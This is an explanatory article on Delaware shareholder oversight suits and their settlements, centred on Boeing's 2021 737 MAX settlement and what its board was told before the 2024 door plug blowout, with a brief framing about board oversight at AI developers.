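# Board reforms won in shareholder oversight settlements, and what they offer AI developers

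## Oversight suits, their settlements and what a board needs to be told

A derivative suit is a lawsuit that shareholders bring on behalf of their company, usually against its directors or officers. In the United States, shareholders often file one after a disaster or repeated legal violations, arguing that the board failed to oversee the business. Many of these suits end in a settlement that a judge must approve, and the settlement often changes how the board learns about problems. For example, the company might set up a board safety committee or have its safety chief report directly to the board.

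Can a settlement of this kind make a board better informed about danger, and would the same terms work at an AI developer? The directors of a company that builds advanced AI depend on employees to tell them what a model can do and how it has failed, much as the directors of an aircraft maker depend on engineers and inspectors. The terms that shareholders won elsewhere may be worth copying if they brought warnings to the board, but it would be good to know first whether they mostly added paperwork.

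### Whose claim it is, and who gets the money

The person who files a derivative suit does not own the claim. If directors' neglect costs a company a large fine, the company has suffered the loss, and the right to sue belongs to the company. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Rule 23.1* (2024) accordingly defines a derivative action as one that enforces a claim the entity itself could assert. (Most large American companies have incorporated in Delaware, and the judges of this court, who sit without juries, hear many of the disputes about their directors' duties.)

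The company therefore appears in the case as a "nominal defendant". The lawyers name it as a party so that the judgment binds it, but they seek money on its behalf. Boeing's 2021 settlement, for instance, sent $237.5 million to Boeing. The shareholder who sued gains through the value of the shares, as every other shareholder does. The judge may also allow that shareholder a modest award out of the lawyers' fee, but the shareholder must swear that nobody has promised them other compensation for serving as plaintiff.

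The lawyers usually work unpaid until they win something, then ask the judge for a fee that depends largely on how much the company gained. In practice they drive many of these suits, and the fee gives them a reason to describe a settlement's benefits generously.

### The oversight duty

The modern duty of oversight came out of a settlement. Caremark International, a health care company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all after federal authorities investigated its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for inattention and the parties settled, so the head of the Court of Chancery had to decide whether to approve the deal.

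In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they have no reason to suspect. Allen (1996) read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, and concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives management and the board timely, accurate information. The system's level of detail is a business judgment, and no system will catch everything. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires.

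The settlement in Caremark, the leading case on what boards must know, included no money. The company promised a compliance committee of four directors, two of them from outside management, which would meet at least four times a year and report to the full board twice a year. Allen called the benefits "very modest", partly because the company already had a working compliance committee, but approved the deal because the claims were extremely weak. The lawyers had asked for $1,025,000 and received $816,000 plus $53,000 in expenses.

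Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees failed to report suspicious transactions to the government. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, set out two ways in which directors can breach the oversight duty:

- They utterly fail to set up any reporting system.
- They set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, which cuts them off from warnings. Claims about red flags belong here: a clear warning reaches the directors and they knowingly do nothing.

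On either branch, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court called this bad faith and placed it under the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care. This matters because Delaware allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for bad faith. Where a company has such a clause, shareholders need to show bad faith to recover damages for poor oversight.

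AmSouth's directors won even though the trial judge accepted that information "was not reaching the board because of ineffective internal controls". The law required only that they make an effort to oversee compliance, and they had. The bank had an anti-money-laundering officer who presented to the board every year, a compliance department of nineteen professionals, and an audit committee that reviewed the program every quarter.

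The Blue Bell Creameries case is an example of a board making no effort at oversight. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in the company's ice cream killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and used them to allege that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time on its agenda for the subject, and no protocol for management to pass on bad results. The company had ten positive listeria tests in 2014. Sanitation appears once in that year's minutes, when an executive told the directors that an outside audit "went well". According to the shareholder, the directors first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the first recall.

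The directors answered that regulators inspected the plants, employees had safety manuals, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, replied that this showed management following the rules but did not show that the board had a system for monitoring food safety. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little but ice cream, so the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it, and the court let the suit go ahead.

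This case calls for caution because the court was ruling on allegations, before any trial, and because Strine expressly declined to examine whether a reporting system was effective. He considered only whether the board had tried to create one, so a Blue Bell board with a food safety committee that met every quarter and heard only good news would probably have had a decent defence.

Red-flag claims depend on what directors actually saw. In September 2025, the Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed against some of a bank's directors over their response to a draft whistleblower complaint that detailed the bank's illegal overdraft fees (*Brewer v. Turner*, described by the law firm Morris James, 2026). A general report of risk is much weaker evidence. In dismissing a second suit against Boeing's directors, Zurn (2026) held in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that a red flag must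 make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty, and that it must point to something similar to the harm that followed.

### From the first request to the release

An oversight suit usually begins with a books-and-records demand, a shareholder's request under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute to inspect company documents. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, but minutes and board presentations are still the main documents shareholders can inspect. Judges have long urged shareholders to start with this demand because the next stage requires specific facts. *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026) notes that if the records show a careful board process, they may dissuade lawyers from suing.

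If the documents look bad, the shareholder files a complaint and faces the rule of demand futility. Because directors manage a company's affairs, including whom it sues, a shareholder must either ask the board to bring the case or show, with specific facts, that the board could not decide impartially. Plaintiffs in oversight suits generally skip the request and argue that too many directors have conflicts for the board to have an impartial majority.

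A director may have a conflict because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability in the suit. If the company's charter excuses carelessness, the shareholder must show that the director is likely to be found in bad faith, so the court has to consider the hardest question in the case before any witness has testified. A director may also be too close to the person the company would sue. At Blue Bell, the shareholder needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors for the claims against two executives, and the lower court found only seven. Strine added an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his decades-long career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

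The defendants challenge the complaint with a motion to dismiss. In deciding the motion, the judge assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. Most oversight claims fail at this point. If a claim survives, the shareholder gains discovery (access to internal emails and sworn testimony). The two sides then often turn to mediation, in which a neutral person helps them negotiate in private.

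The parties write any agreement into a stipulation and file it with the court. Shareholders then receive a notice that describes the claims, the terms and the fee the lawyers want, and explains how to object. The judge holds a hearing. If the judge approves the settlement, the company releases the claims that the stipulation covers, and no shareholder can revive them on its behalf. The whole process can take years. According to Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, made their first records demand in February 2021, reached a preliminary resolution in April 2025 and had a final approval hearing set for that September.

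### Why they settle, and who pays

Most suits that survive dismissal settle because both sides fear a trial. The shareholder's lawyers would have to prove what directors knew, which is much harder than pleading it, and they earn nothing if they lose. The directors face discovery, bad publicity and a possible finding of bad faith, which no charter clause can excuse.

Insurance also gives directors a reason to settle. Delaware law lets a company cover its directors' legal costs in a derivative suit but generally does not let it reimburse what they pay to settle one, since the company would then be paying itself. Companies buy directors' and officers' liability insurance to cover these payments, and the insurer usually funds the cash part of a settlement. The policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only after a court has finally found it, so directors who settle keep cover that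 they might lose if they went to trial and lost.

Directors seldom pay from their own pockets. The company bears the cost of the governance terms, which are the parts of the settlement that change how it is run. If the settlement changes anyone's behaviour, it will probably be through those terms.

### What the judge tests

Federal judges ask whether a derivative settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Delaware judges apply a similar test, which they tend to phrase as "fair and reasonable". Under the Delaware Court of Chancery's rule, the judge must find that the suing shareholder and their lawyers represented the company adequately, that shareholders had proper notice, and that the parties bargained at arm's length. The relief must also fall within a range of reasonable results, given the strength of the claims, the cost and risk of continuing the suit, the breadth of the release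 and any objections.

In *Knight v. Miller*, Will (2023) assessed a settlement mainly by comparing what the company would give up (the "give") with what it would receive (the "get"). The case concerned stock awards that a hospital company made to its directors and officers during the market fall of March 2020. It was not an oversight suit, but the same approval rule applied. The company would have given up its claims in return for governance terms alone, and the judge refused to approve the settlement. The company had adopted the most useful changes before the settlement, so they could not count as part of the "get". The judge called most of the remaining terms "trifling", such as training and an outside review whose advice the directors could disregard.

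Another Chancery judge rejected a settlement at Goldman Sachs for a related reason, as the Delaware Supreme Court later recounted. Damages claims are assets of the company, and the directors wanted to extinguish the claims against themselves by having the company promise "corporate hygiene".

These refusals show that judges look at the content of governance terms, but approval is weak evidence that the terms will work. By the time of the hearing both sides want the deal, and Allen observed in 1996 that objectors with lawyers are rare, so often nobody argues against it before the judge. The required findings concern the settlement at the time of the hearing, and none requires a later check on whether the directors learned anything they would otherwise have missed.

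### Four questions about what reaches the board

A judge in an oversight suit asks whether the directors tried to oversee the company, but preventing the next disaster depends on whether a warning would have reached them. AmSouth's directors tried and still didn't hear what they needed to hear. Four questions help in judging any governance term. Suppose a factory makes pressure cookers, and a test engineer discovers that the lid lock sometimes gives way.

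1. Does the information reach the board? The engineer enters the fault in the plant's defect log, and no rule obliges anyone to tell a director what the log contains.
2. How soon? The fault appears in the next quarterly safety report, eleven weeks and 40,000 cookers later.
3. Does it travel by a route that management cannot filter? The finding has to pass through the head of production, who loses a bonus if the line stops and who leaves it off the slides.
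4. Does it arrive in a form that shows when directors must act? The directors receive the finding as one of sixty items marked yellow, and nothing tells them what failure rate should halt shipments.

By the shareholder's account, Blue Bell failed the first three, because bad test results went no further than management for about two years while a good audit went straight to the board. The fourth is easier to overlook, and the law may work against it. A warning that arrives late, softened or buried will rarely count as a red flag, because directors must have seen it and understood that it called for action. A blunt warning creates legal exposure that a vague one does not, so whoever drafts the board papers has a reason to keep them vague. Directors who deliberately avoid bad news are still acting in bad faith, but a shareholder has to prove that, often from minutes that the same directors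 approved.

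## Boeing's 2021 settlement and what it added

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The accidents killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) forced the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to correct the plane's tendency to pitch up, but the software depended on a single faulty sensor, and the company had not explained it adequately to pilots or regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months. In 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion in litigation-related costs. Morgan Zurn, the judge in the shareholders' suit, gave this account in the Delaware Court of Chancery's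 *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022).

Shareholders began demanding Boeing's records in April 2019. A construction union's fund took its demand to trial and obtained more than 41,000 documents, including some that Boeing had withheld from other shareholders as privileged. Two public pension funds, one for New York State employees and one for Colorado firefighters and police, later led the combined suit. By then they held about 44,100 documents. In the complaint, which the New York State Comptroller has posted, the funds argued that Boeing would have handed over anything that cleared the directors. That argument helps a plaintiff because, if the minutes don't mention safety, the judge may infer that the board didn't discuss it.

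### The ruling of September 2021

The directors asked Zurn to dismiss the suit. On 7 September 2021 the judge let the main claim go ahead, having found that the funds had adequately alleged several gaps in what the board knew:

- No board committee had the job of overseeing airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk.
- Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda.
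- Management had no set duty to brief the directors on safety. It did so now and then, and mostly passed on good news.
- Employees' complaints about safety had no route to the directors.

Blue Bell's board had much the same gaps, and Zurn relied on the Blue Bell ruling to infer that Boeing's directors had acted in bad faith. The claim also survived on the red-flag branch of the oversight duty. The funds alleged that the Lion Air crash was a clear warning and that the directors did little about it in the months before the second crash. The board held its first call about the Lion Air crash almost four weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

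Judge Zurn ruled only on allegations and never found any director liable. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a separate claim about the departing chief executive's pay.

### What Boeing agreed to

The two sides had met with a mediator four days before the ruling. They reached a deal in principle on 6 October and filed the stipulation on 5 November 2021, with the governance terms attached as Exhibit A.

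The directors' and officers' insurers were to pay Boeing $237.5 million, less the lawyers' fee. Under the payment clause, quoted in The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' insurance, the insurers had 20 business days from the settlement's effective date to pay, and neither Boeing nor the directors owed any part of the sum.

Most of the governance terms concern the Aerospace Safety Committee, Boeing's board safety committee. Boeing told shareholders in its 2020 proxy statement that the committee would oversee the design, development, manufacturing, operation, maintenance and delivery of its products and services. Exhibit A changed the committee's charter so that named executives had to bring it specific information. The Chief Aerospace Safety Officer and the chief engineer had to ensure that it received a report on safety performance at least every six months. The subjects they had to cover included:

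- employees' submissions to Speak Up, an internal reporting portal
- airworthiness directives, which are FAA orders to correct an unsafe condition
- new FAA certificates approving a design or its production
- significant communications with the FAA.

The Chief Compliance Officer also had to report to the committee, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by the funds' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser. The committee had to tell the full board what it had discussed and done, and the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer had to report to the board at least twice a year.

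These terms make it hard for Boeing's directors to hear nothing about safety, but do less to ensure that they hear about problems quickly. If a fault emerged just after one report, directors might not learn of it until the next, nearly six months later, unless an executive judged it significant enough to raise sooner. The reports also come from management, and none of the terms the lawyers described to the judge set a failure rate or type of event that would require directors to act.

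#### The ombudsperson

The ombudsperson program gave some employees a partial way around management. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to a unit of Boeing employees, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). These employees act for the regulator while Boeing pays their salaries, which leaves them open to pressure from their managers. Ombuds Blog, a site about the ombuds profession, reproduces the clause from Exhibit A:

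- Boeing had nine months from the court's scheduling order to set up the program. The ombudsperson would be a neutral person to whom members of the ODA unit could bring work-related concerns, including concerns about their independence.
- The ombudsperson reports to the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer. Boeing must consult the Aerospace Safety Committee when it selects or removes the ombudsperson.
- The ombudsperson tells management and the committee about significant issues without revealing who raised them.
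- At least once a year, the ombudsperson meets the committee in executive session, which usually means that management leaves the room.
- If the ombudsperson thinks that management is not dealing with an issue adequately, they may go to the committee directly at any time.

The ombudsperson's right to go directly to the committee is probably the most valuable term in the settlement, since it lets a warning reach directors even when management would rather it didn't. But it depends on the ombudsperson being willing to bypass their own boss. The committee can also offer the ombudsperson only fairly weak protection, because Boeing has to consult it before removing them but doesn't need its agreement.

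The program is also limited to members of the ODA unit, as The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* correctly reported. The funds' lawyers described it more broadly. Joel Friedlander, who argued for the funds, told Zurn that it would carry the concerns of "actual line employees", including pilots and mechanics, up to the board, and Lieff Cabraser's summary refers to a channel for Boeing employees. A mechanic outside the unit could still use Speak Up, whose submissions now had to feature in the committee's reports, but gained no confidential adviser with access to directors. The narrow scope may reflect a dispute with the regulator, since Boeing had recently resolved civil penalties under the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022).

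Boeing met the nine-month deadline, which ran from Zurn's scheduling order of 24 November 2021 to late August 2022. The company appointed Mark Fava, an experienced aviation lawyer, in June 2022, according to Ombuds Blog's *Boeing Touts Ombuds in Latest Safety Report* (2024).

#### Directors, pay and disclosure

Boeing also had one year to add a director with expertise in aerospace, engineering or product safety oversight, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety*. Two directors already qualified, and from then on the board needed at least three. Only independent directors could sit on the safety committee, and they had to have relevant expertise "to the extent possible", as Friedlander put it.

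The remaining terms required Boeing to:

- write the separation of its chair and chief executive into its bylaws
- keep considering safety measures when it set top executives' pay
- tell the public what safety improvements it had made since the crashes.

The ombudsperson program had to last at least five years and everything else at least four. When Zurn asked how firmly Boeing's documents would fix these changes in place, Katherine Benson, another lawyer for the funds, replied that the separation of chair and chief executive would be a permanent change to the bylaws. The expertise requirement went into the company's *Corporate Governance Principles*, which the board can amend by itself. The version on Boeing's website requires three directors with that expertise. But if the four years ran from the final judgment of March 2022, Boeing's duty to keep most of these terms ended in March 2026.

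### Which terms were new

Boeing had started changing its board well before it settled. New language in Exhibit A is bold and underlined, which helps separate what the funds won from what the company already had. But the markup only shows changes between documents, and executives may already have been briefing the committee on some of the listed subjects.

| Subject | In place before the stipulation | Added by the stipulation | Minimum duration |
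|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | Committee since 2019 | Independent directors only, with expertise where possible | 4 years |
| Safety reports | Committee charter without these requirements | Named executives, listed subjects, minimum frequency | 4 years |
| Ombudsperson | Nothing | The whole program | 5 years |
| Director expertise | Two directors with relevant expertise | A third director, and a standing minimum of three | 4 years |
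| Separate chair and chief executive | In practice since October 2019, in the governance principles since June 2020 | A bylaw | 4 years, though the funds' lawyer called it permanent |
| Executive pay | Safety measures already considered | A promise to continue | 4 years |
| Public reporting | Some reforms described in proxy statements | A duty to disclose safety improvements | 4 years |

Boeing had already separated the roles of chair and chief executive before the settlement. It reported in its 2021 proxy statement that the board chose an independent chair in October 2019 and amended the governance principles the following June, after a shareholder vote. The settlement's bylaw made the separation harder to reverse but didn't change who ran the board.

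The safety committee predates the settlement, although it is easily mistaken for a result of it. Boeing announced the committee on 25 September 2019, more than two years before the stipulation, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing Names New Safety Panel* (2019) reported the same day. The announcement came six months after the second crash and eight days before a shareholder filed the first derivative complaint. Shareholders had already demanded records by then, so the threat of a suit may have had some influence.

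By January 2021 federal prosecutors had already given Boeing credit for the committee. That month Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a criminal charge but suspend it while the company meets set conditions. The charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States, because two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for its airline customers and $500 million for the families of the dead.

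In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), prosecutors listed the steps that Boeing had already taken:

- The board had created the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee.
- The company had brought its scattered safety functions together in a Product and Services Safety organisation.
- All engineers now reported through the chief engineer instead of through the business units that depended on their work.
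- Boeing supervised its technical pilots more closely and had new rules for their dealings with regulators.

Prosecutors also decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor, partly because it had improved its compliance program and internal controls. They may have been too generous, since the Department of Justice later determined that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance program, and in particular by not tying it closely enough to the company's safety and quality programs. That finding appears in a non-prosecution agreement that Boeing (2025) dates to 29 May 2025.

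The committee and the central safety organisation therefore came before the settlement, although later accounts often present Boeing's reforms as a single package. For example, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns on Bad Faith* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a law firm's memo on the 2026 opinion, describes the board as having created a safety committee "composed of independent directors with relevant expertise". The committee dates from 2019, but the requirement that all its members be independent came from the stipulation. Presenting the reforms together makes it harder to tell what shareholder suits achieve, and the same difficulty arises with Alphabet's settlements.

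The required reports, the ombudsperson and the standing minimum of three expert directors can fairly be credited to the settlement. These are smaller changes than creating the committee, but they deal more directly with how information reaches the committee.

### The approval hearing

At the settlement hearing before Zurn on 23 February 2022, Friedlander conceded that the half of the case about the directors' conduct before the Lion Air crash would have been very hard to win. To recover the full $20 billion, the funds would have had to prove that the directors' bad faith in that period led Boeing to build and sell a defective plane. The claim that directors should have acted between the two crashes was stronger, but it covered only part of the loss.

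Even that part probably exceeded the insurance, which came to $550 million. The directors most likely to be liable had far less money than that themselves. Friedlander also said the funds had to choose between the insurers' money and the directors' own, since nobody would agree to a settlement that drew on both. Because insurance limited how much the funds could realistically recover, they made governance terms a priority and negotiated them separately with Boeing. Corporate governance staff from the New York comptroller's office helped devise the terms.

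Friedlander also worried about what would happen without a deal. He expected Boeing's board to appoint a special litigation committee, a group of directors that can take over a derivative suit and decide whether to pursue, settle or drop it. The case would probably have stopped for a long time while legal costs used up the insurance. The committee might then have settled for less money and without the governance terms.

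#### The objections

Boeing's agent mailed notices to 96,282 shareholders, and only two objected. One of them, Michael Leahey, complained that the deal was unfair to small shareholders and failed to hold the directors accountable, and that the negotiators had excluded individual investors.

Clinton Krislov represented Walter Ryan, a shareholder with about $6 million in Boeing stock. Ryan had complained that the notice did not say how much insurance was available, and Boeing then disclosed the figure. Krislov pointed out that the settlement took only 43% of that insurance and recovered about 1% of Boeing's losses. He also wanted some directors to pay some of their own money. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, had left with about $62 million, and Krislov thought that even $1 million from him would have sent a signal.

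Ryan's other request was for a director certified to fly Boeing's newest plane. At the hearing, Krislov said that a regular report to the board from someone who had flown the plane or its simulator would also be enough. He argued that people testing the 737 MAX had experienced the problem with MCAS but had no direct connection to the directors.

Zurn asked why the new reports and the ombudsperson would not achieve the same thing. Krislov answered that someone who does the work describes it better than people "three levels upward", who may adjust the story to suit themselves.

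It was a reasonable point, since the settlement's regular reports still come through senior executives, and a pilot outside the ODA unit could not use the ombudsperson. A mandatory report from test pilots would have required little of Boeing. But because it would have been designed around the last accident, it would probably have missed a factory fault like the one behind the 2024 door plug blowout. A broader version would let the people who test or inspect any kind of product report to the board in their own words.

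#### Why the judge approved it

Zurn approved the settlement that afternoon, after noting that a judge's role is not to perfect every term. Boeing gave up claims that looked strong but could have been taken over by a special litigation committee. In return, it received the largest sum the court had approved in an oversight case. Full repayment was impossible, since even the whole $550 million would have covered only a small part of the damage.

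Zurn said the desire for directors to pay or apologise was understandable, but doubted that a judge could reject an otherwise reasonable settlement for lack of contrition. A trial might have produced a finding of liability and more money, but it could not have produced governance reforms. As for the pilot, the judge thought that expert directors, better reporting and the ombudsperson already addressed the problem Ryan had identified.

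Zurn described the reforms as "wide-ranging, but also targeted" and concluded that they would directly improve Boeing's oversight for four to five years. She based this prediction on the text of the terms. The safety committee was more than two years old by then, but nobody at the hearing described what management had been telling it or what it had missed. She also counted the bylaw and the promise about executive pay among the benefits, although both continued existing practice. Unlike the settlement in *Knight v. Miller*, this one included $237.5 million, so it did not depend on whether those two terms were new.

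The lawyers received $18.26 million including expenses, or 7.69% of the settlement. Their clients had agreed to up to 12.5%, and Zurn found the lower figure more than reasonable. The Colorado fund asked for $12,500 for its work and received $5,000, which came out of the lawyers' fee. Boeing received the rest of the settlement, about $219 million.

#### How anyone would enforce it

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022) followed on 22 March. Boeing and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. The court retained jurisdiction to resolve disputes about the settlement after closing the case. But the order let the parties agree to reasonable deadline extensions without returning to the judge, and to amend the terms if the changes were not materially inconsistent with the order.

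The order did not require Boeing to tell the court whether the safety reports had reached the committee, and it appointed nobody to check. The disclosure term covered safety improvements, so Boeing could satisfy it without publishing what executives told the directors. To enforce the reporting terms, a shareholder would first have to find out that Boeing had broken them, probably through another books-and-records demand.

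## What Boeing's board was told before the 2024 door plug blowout

On 5 January 2024, less than two years after Zurn approved the settlement, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 MAX as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma used Section 220 to obtain the papers that management had given Boeing's directors, then sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Zurn dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. Her opinion describes the papers in detail, giving a rare account of what a board is told after this kind of settlement.

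The account is incomplete because the funds selected the evidence that made the directors look careless, Boeing responded with its own exhibits, and no director testified about what they had understood or asked.

### How safety information reached the directors

The board met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety each time. At every meeting, management updated the board on safety risks, quality risks and production targets in the division that builds airliners. The Chief Aerospace Safety Officer also briefed the board twice a year, as the settlement required.

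The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, though at least four of those meetings came after the accident. It received four kinds of report:

- Risk register reports tracked known problems, such as poor recordkeeping and debris left inside airplanes, and what management was doing about them.
- In-service safety reports described recent incidents involving Boeing aircraft, their causes and Boeing's response.
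- Implementation reports followed the progress of Boeing's safety management system, a company-wide method for finding hazards and controlling them. They included news of Speak Up, the internal reporting portal.
- Special attention reports dealt with matters that needed the committee's attention, such as the amount of rework (repairs to earlier defects).

The Audit Committee monitored Boeing's compliance with FAA rules and the deferred prosecution agreement, and received a yearly report on the company's main compliance risks. All this went well beyond the settlement's minimum of one safety report to the committee every six months.

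Boeing also aimed to tell the board or the safety committee about significant incidents and regulatory actions within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more in the following week, and arranged for some of its members to join an inspection of the factory on 18 January. After the Lion Air crash, the board had taken almost four weeks to hold a call.

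The 24-hour aim suits accidents and regulators' orders. A factory mistake may involve neither, and then directors have to learn about it from the slower periodic reports.

### Four missing bolts

*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) is the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit opening the airline doesn't need. The one in this accident was about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Four bolts stop the plug from sliding upward out of the fittings that hold it in place.

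Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier, had built the fuselage. On 1 September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets beside the left door plug. A contractor for Spirit signed a record stating that workers had replaced them, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. The contractor later said he had confused the plane with another. Spirit then judged the damage acceptable, but Boeing disagreed, so the rivets were still there in mid-September.

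To reach the rivets, Boeing's workers had to take out the four bolts and open the plug. Boeing's rules required a removal record for this, an entry in the production system that cancels the earlier inspection approval and lists the steps and inspections needed to restore the part. On 18 September somebody opened the plug without creating one. Spirit's workers replaced the rivets, and early the next evening somebody closed the plug without putting the bolts back.

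No one had recorded opening the plug, so inspectors had no prompt to check it. Workers then fitted the cabin wall over the plug. The inspector who gave final approval for that stage on 20 September checked that the rivet paperwork was complete but did not look at the plane.

On later flights the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch, until it came free at about 14,830 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries and the plane landed safely. The NTSB said even one properly installed bolt could have kept the plug in place, Good Morning America reported, and the agency had not been able to identify who left the bolts out.

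Inexperience probably contributed. Plugs rarely had to be opened, and the most experienced member of the 24-person door team, who usually did the job, was on leave both days. None of the four other door workers investigators interviewed had ever opened one.

Managers knew about the repair. By 17 September, staff had raised the rivets to a third tier of factory management as an unresolved production problem. Someone noted in the tracking system that day that any removal needed a record first, but the record still went missing.

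### What the directors had heard about each link

The accident combined several weaknesses that Boeing had known about for years. The board had heard about most of them in general terms, though directors could not have known about the rivets on one particular plane.

| What went wrong in September 2023 | What directors had heard beforehand |
|---|---|
| Spirit delivered a fuselage with faulty rivets | Frequent updates on defects in Spirit's parts and plans to reduce them |
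| Boeing had to reopen finished work | Figures showing that rework had risen since 2022 |
| Nobody on shift had experience of opening a plug | That the workforce was new and inexperienced, and that training was under way |
| Workers signed off steps incorrectly | That incorrect sign-offs were a persistent compliance risk |
| Nobody created a removal record | That the FAA had sent letters and notices about compliance, apparently without their subject |

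The board's response to supplier defects is the clearest example of directors acting on what they heard. Spirit made about 70% of each 737 MAX, and during 2023 management repeatedly told the board and the Audit Committee about flaws in Spirit's fuselages and the cost of repairing them. In October the board authorised Boeing to put $100 million into Spirit to help with its finances and operations. By then the bolts were missing from the accident plane. Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit in December 2025, according to Boeing (2026).

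#### Three years of "steady" noncompliance

Factory workers stamp each production step to certify that they have done it properly. If a stamped step was not done properly, the stamp may be fraud or an honest mistake, but either way the plane's records are wrong.

Zurn traces what directors heard about this problem:

- In the first half of 2022, reports to the safety committee rated stamping allegations as a moderate risk. Management had two corrective plans in progress.
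- The 2022 compliance report to the Audit Committee placed stamping in a high-priority category. It described a year of work, including an analysis of causes, mandatory training and simpler instructions.
- In the 2023 report, management wrote that noncompliance had stayed "steady" from 2021 through 2023 and that its efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. It attributed much of the problem to employees' confusion, and had responded with more training and communication.

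This is probably the most useful evidence in the opinion for judging the reforms. The information reached the right directors, and management admitted that its plans weren't working. But Zurn describes no target for reducing bad stamps, no deadline, and no point at which the directors would insist on a different remedy. Directors may have pressed management in the meetings, but she doesn't say so. Because reporting was annual, a year could also pass before the Audit Committee learned that a plan had failed.

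Stamping played a minor part in the accident. Boeing caught the Spirit contractor's false entry before it did any harm. Workers also misused the "short stamp", the mark for a partly finished job, and the NTSB found that using it correctly might have given someone a chance to notice the missing bolts.

#### The problem that stayed below the board

Removal records mattered much more. The NTSB's finding of probable cause centres on Boeing's failure to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the parts removal process. Boeing had plenty of evidence that they were struggling with it:

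- The written procedure ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which it applied. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years.
- It featured in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. Boeing disclosed nine of these itself and the FAA raised the other seven.
- Boeing sent staff 12 alerts about the procedure between 2020 and 2023. One, which reminded all employees to document removals, went out eight weeks before somebody opened the plug.
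- Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024, a period that includes the first months after the accident.
- In June 2023 Boeing opened a risk review called "Removals", which it had not finished by the time of the accident.

Little of this seems to have reached the directors in a form they could use. The funds could point only to the 2022 and 2023 compliance reports, in which management mentioned FAA letters of investigation and notices of formal action, and could not allege that the directors knew what the letters were about. The two committees received regular updates on recordkeeping, but the examples in the opinion concern stamping. The funds had the committees' papers and a strong reason to quote any warning about removals, so the directors probably never saw a plain statement that workers kept taking parts off planes without recording it.

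One explanation is that each item looked minor. The FAA's seven interventions were "compliance actions", which the agency uses to correct unintentional lapses without formal enforcement. The settlement required reports only on *significant* communications with the FAA, and an executive could reasonably have decided that none of the seven qualified. Sixteen issues with one procedure should have looked more serious, but the committee could know about them only if somebody added them up and reported the total.

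The FAA also missed the pattern. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 alleged noncompliances at Renton, none of which specifically cited the removal procedure. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's audit planning and records systems could not identify repeated problems. According to CBS News, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the accident was preventable because the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA.

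By 4 March 2024, a special FAA audit carried out after the blowout had identified 97 alleged noncompliances, including failures by both Boeing and Spirit to meet quality control requirements. The total does not show how many of these the directors already knew about. The FAA had also capped 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month, and it did not agree to an increase to 42 until October 2025, according to Boeing (2025).

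### Weak connections to the factory floor

The board's reports were well organised, but several of the safety committee's reports drew on Boeing's safety management system, which was not yet fully in place on the 737 production line, where the error that caused the accident happened. The NTSB asked 15 people from the line, including managers and some Spirit contractors, what a safety management system was, and none could explain it. The NTSB also found that the system had not identified the risk of this kind of error.

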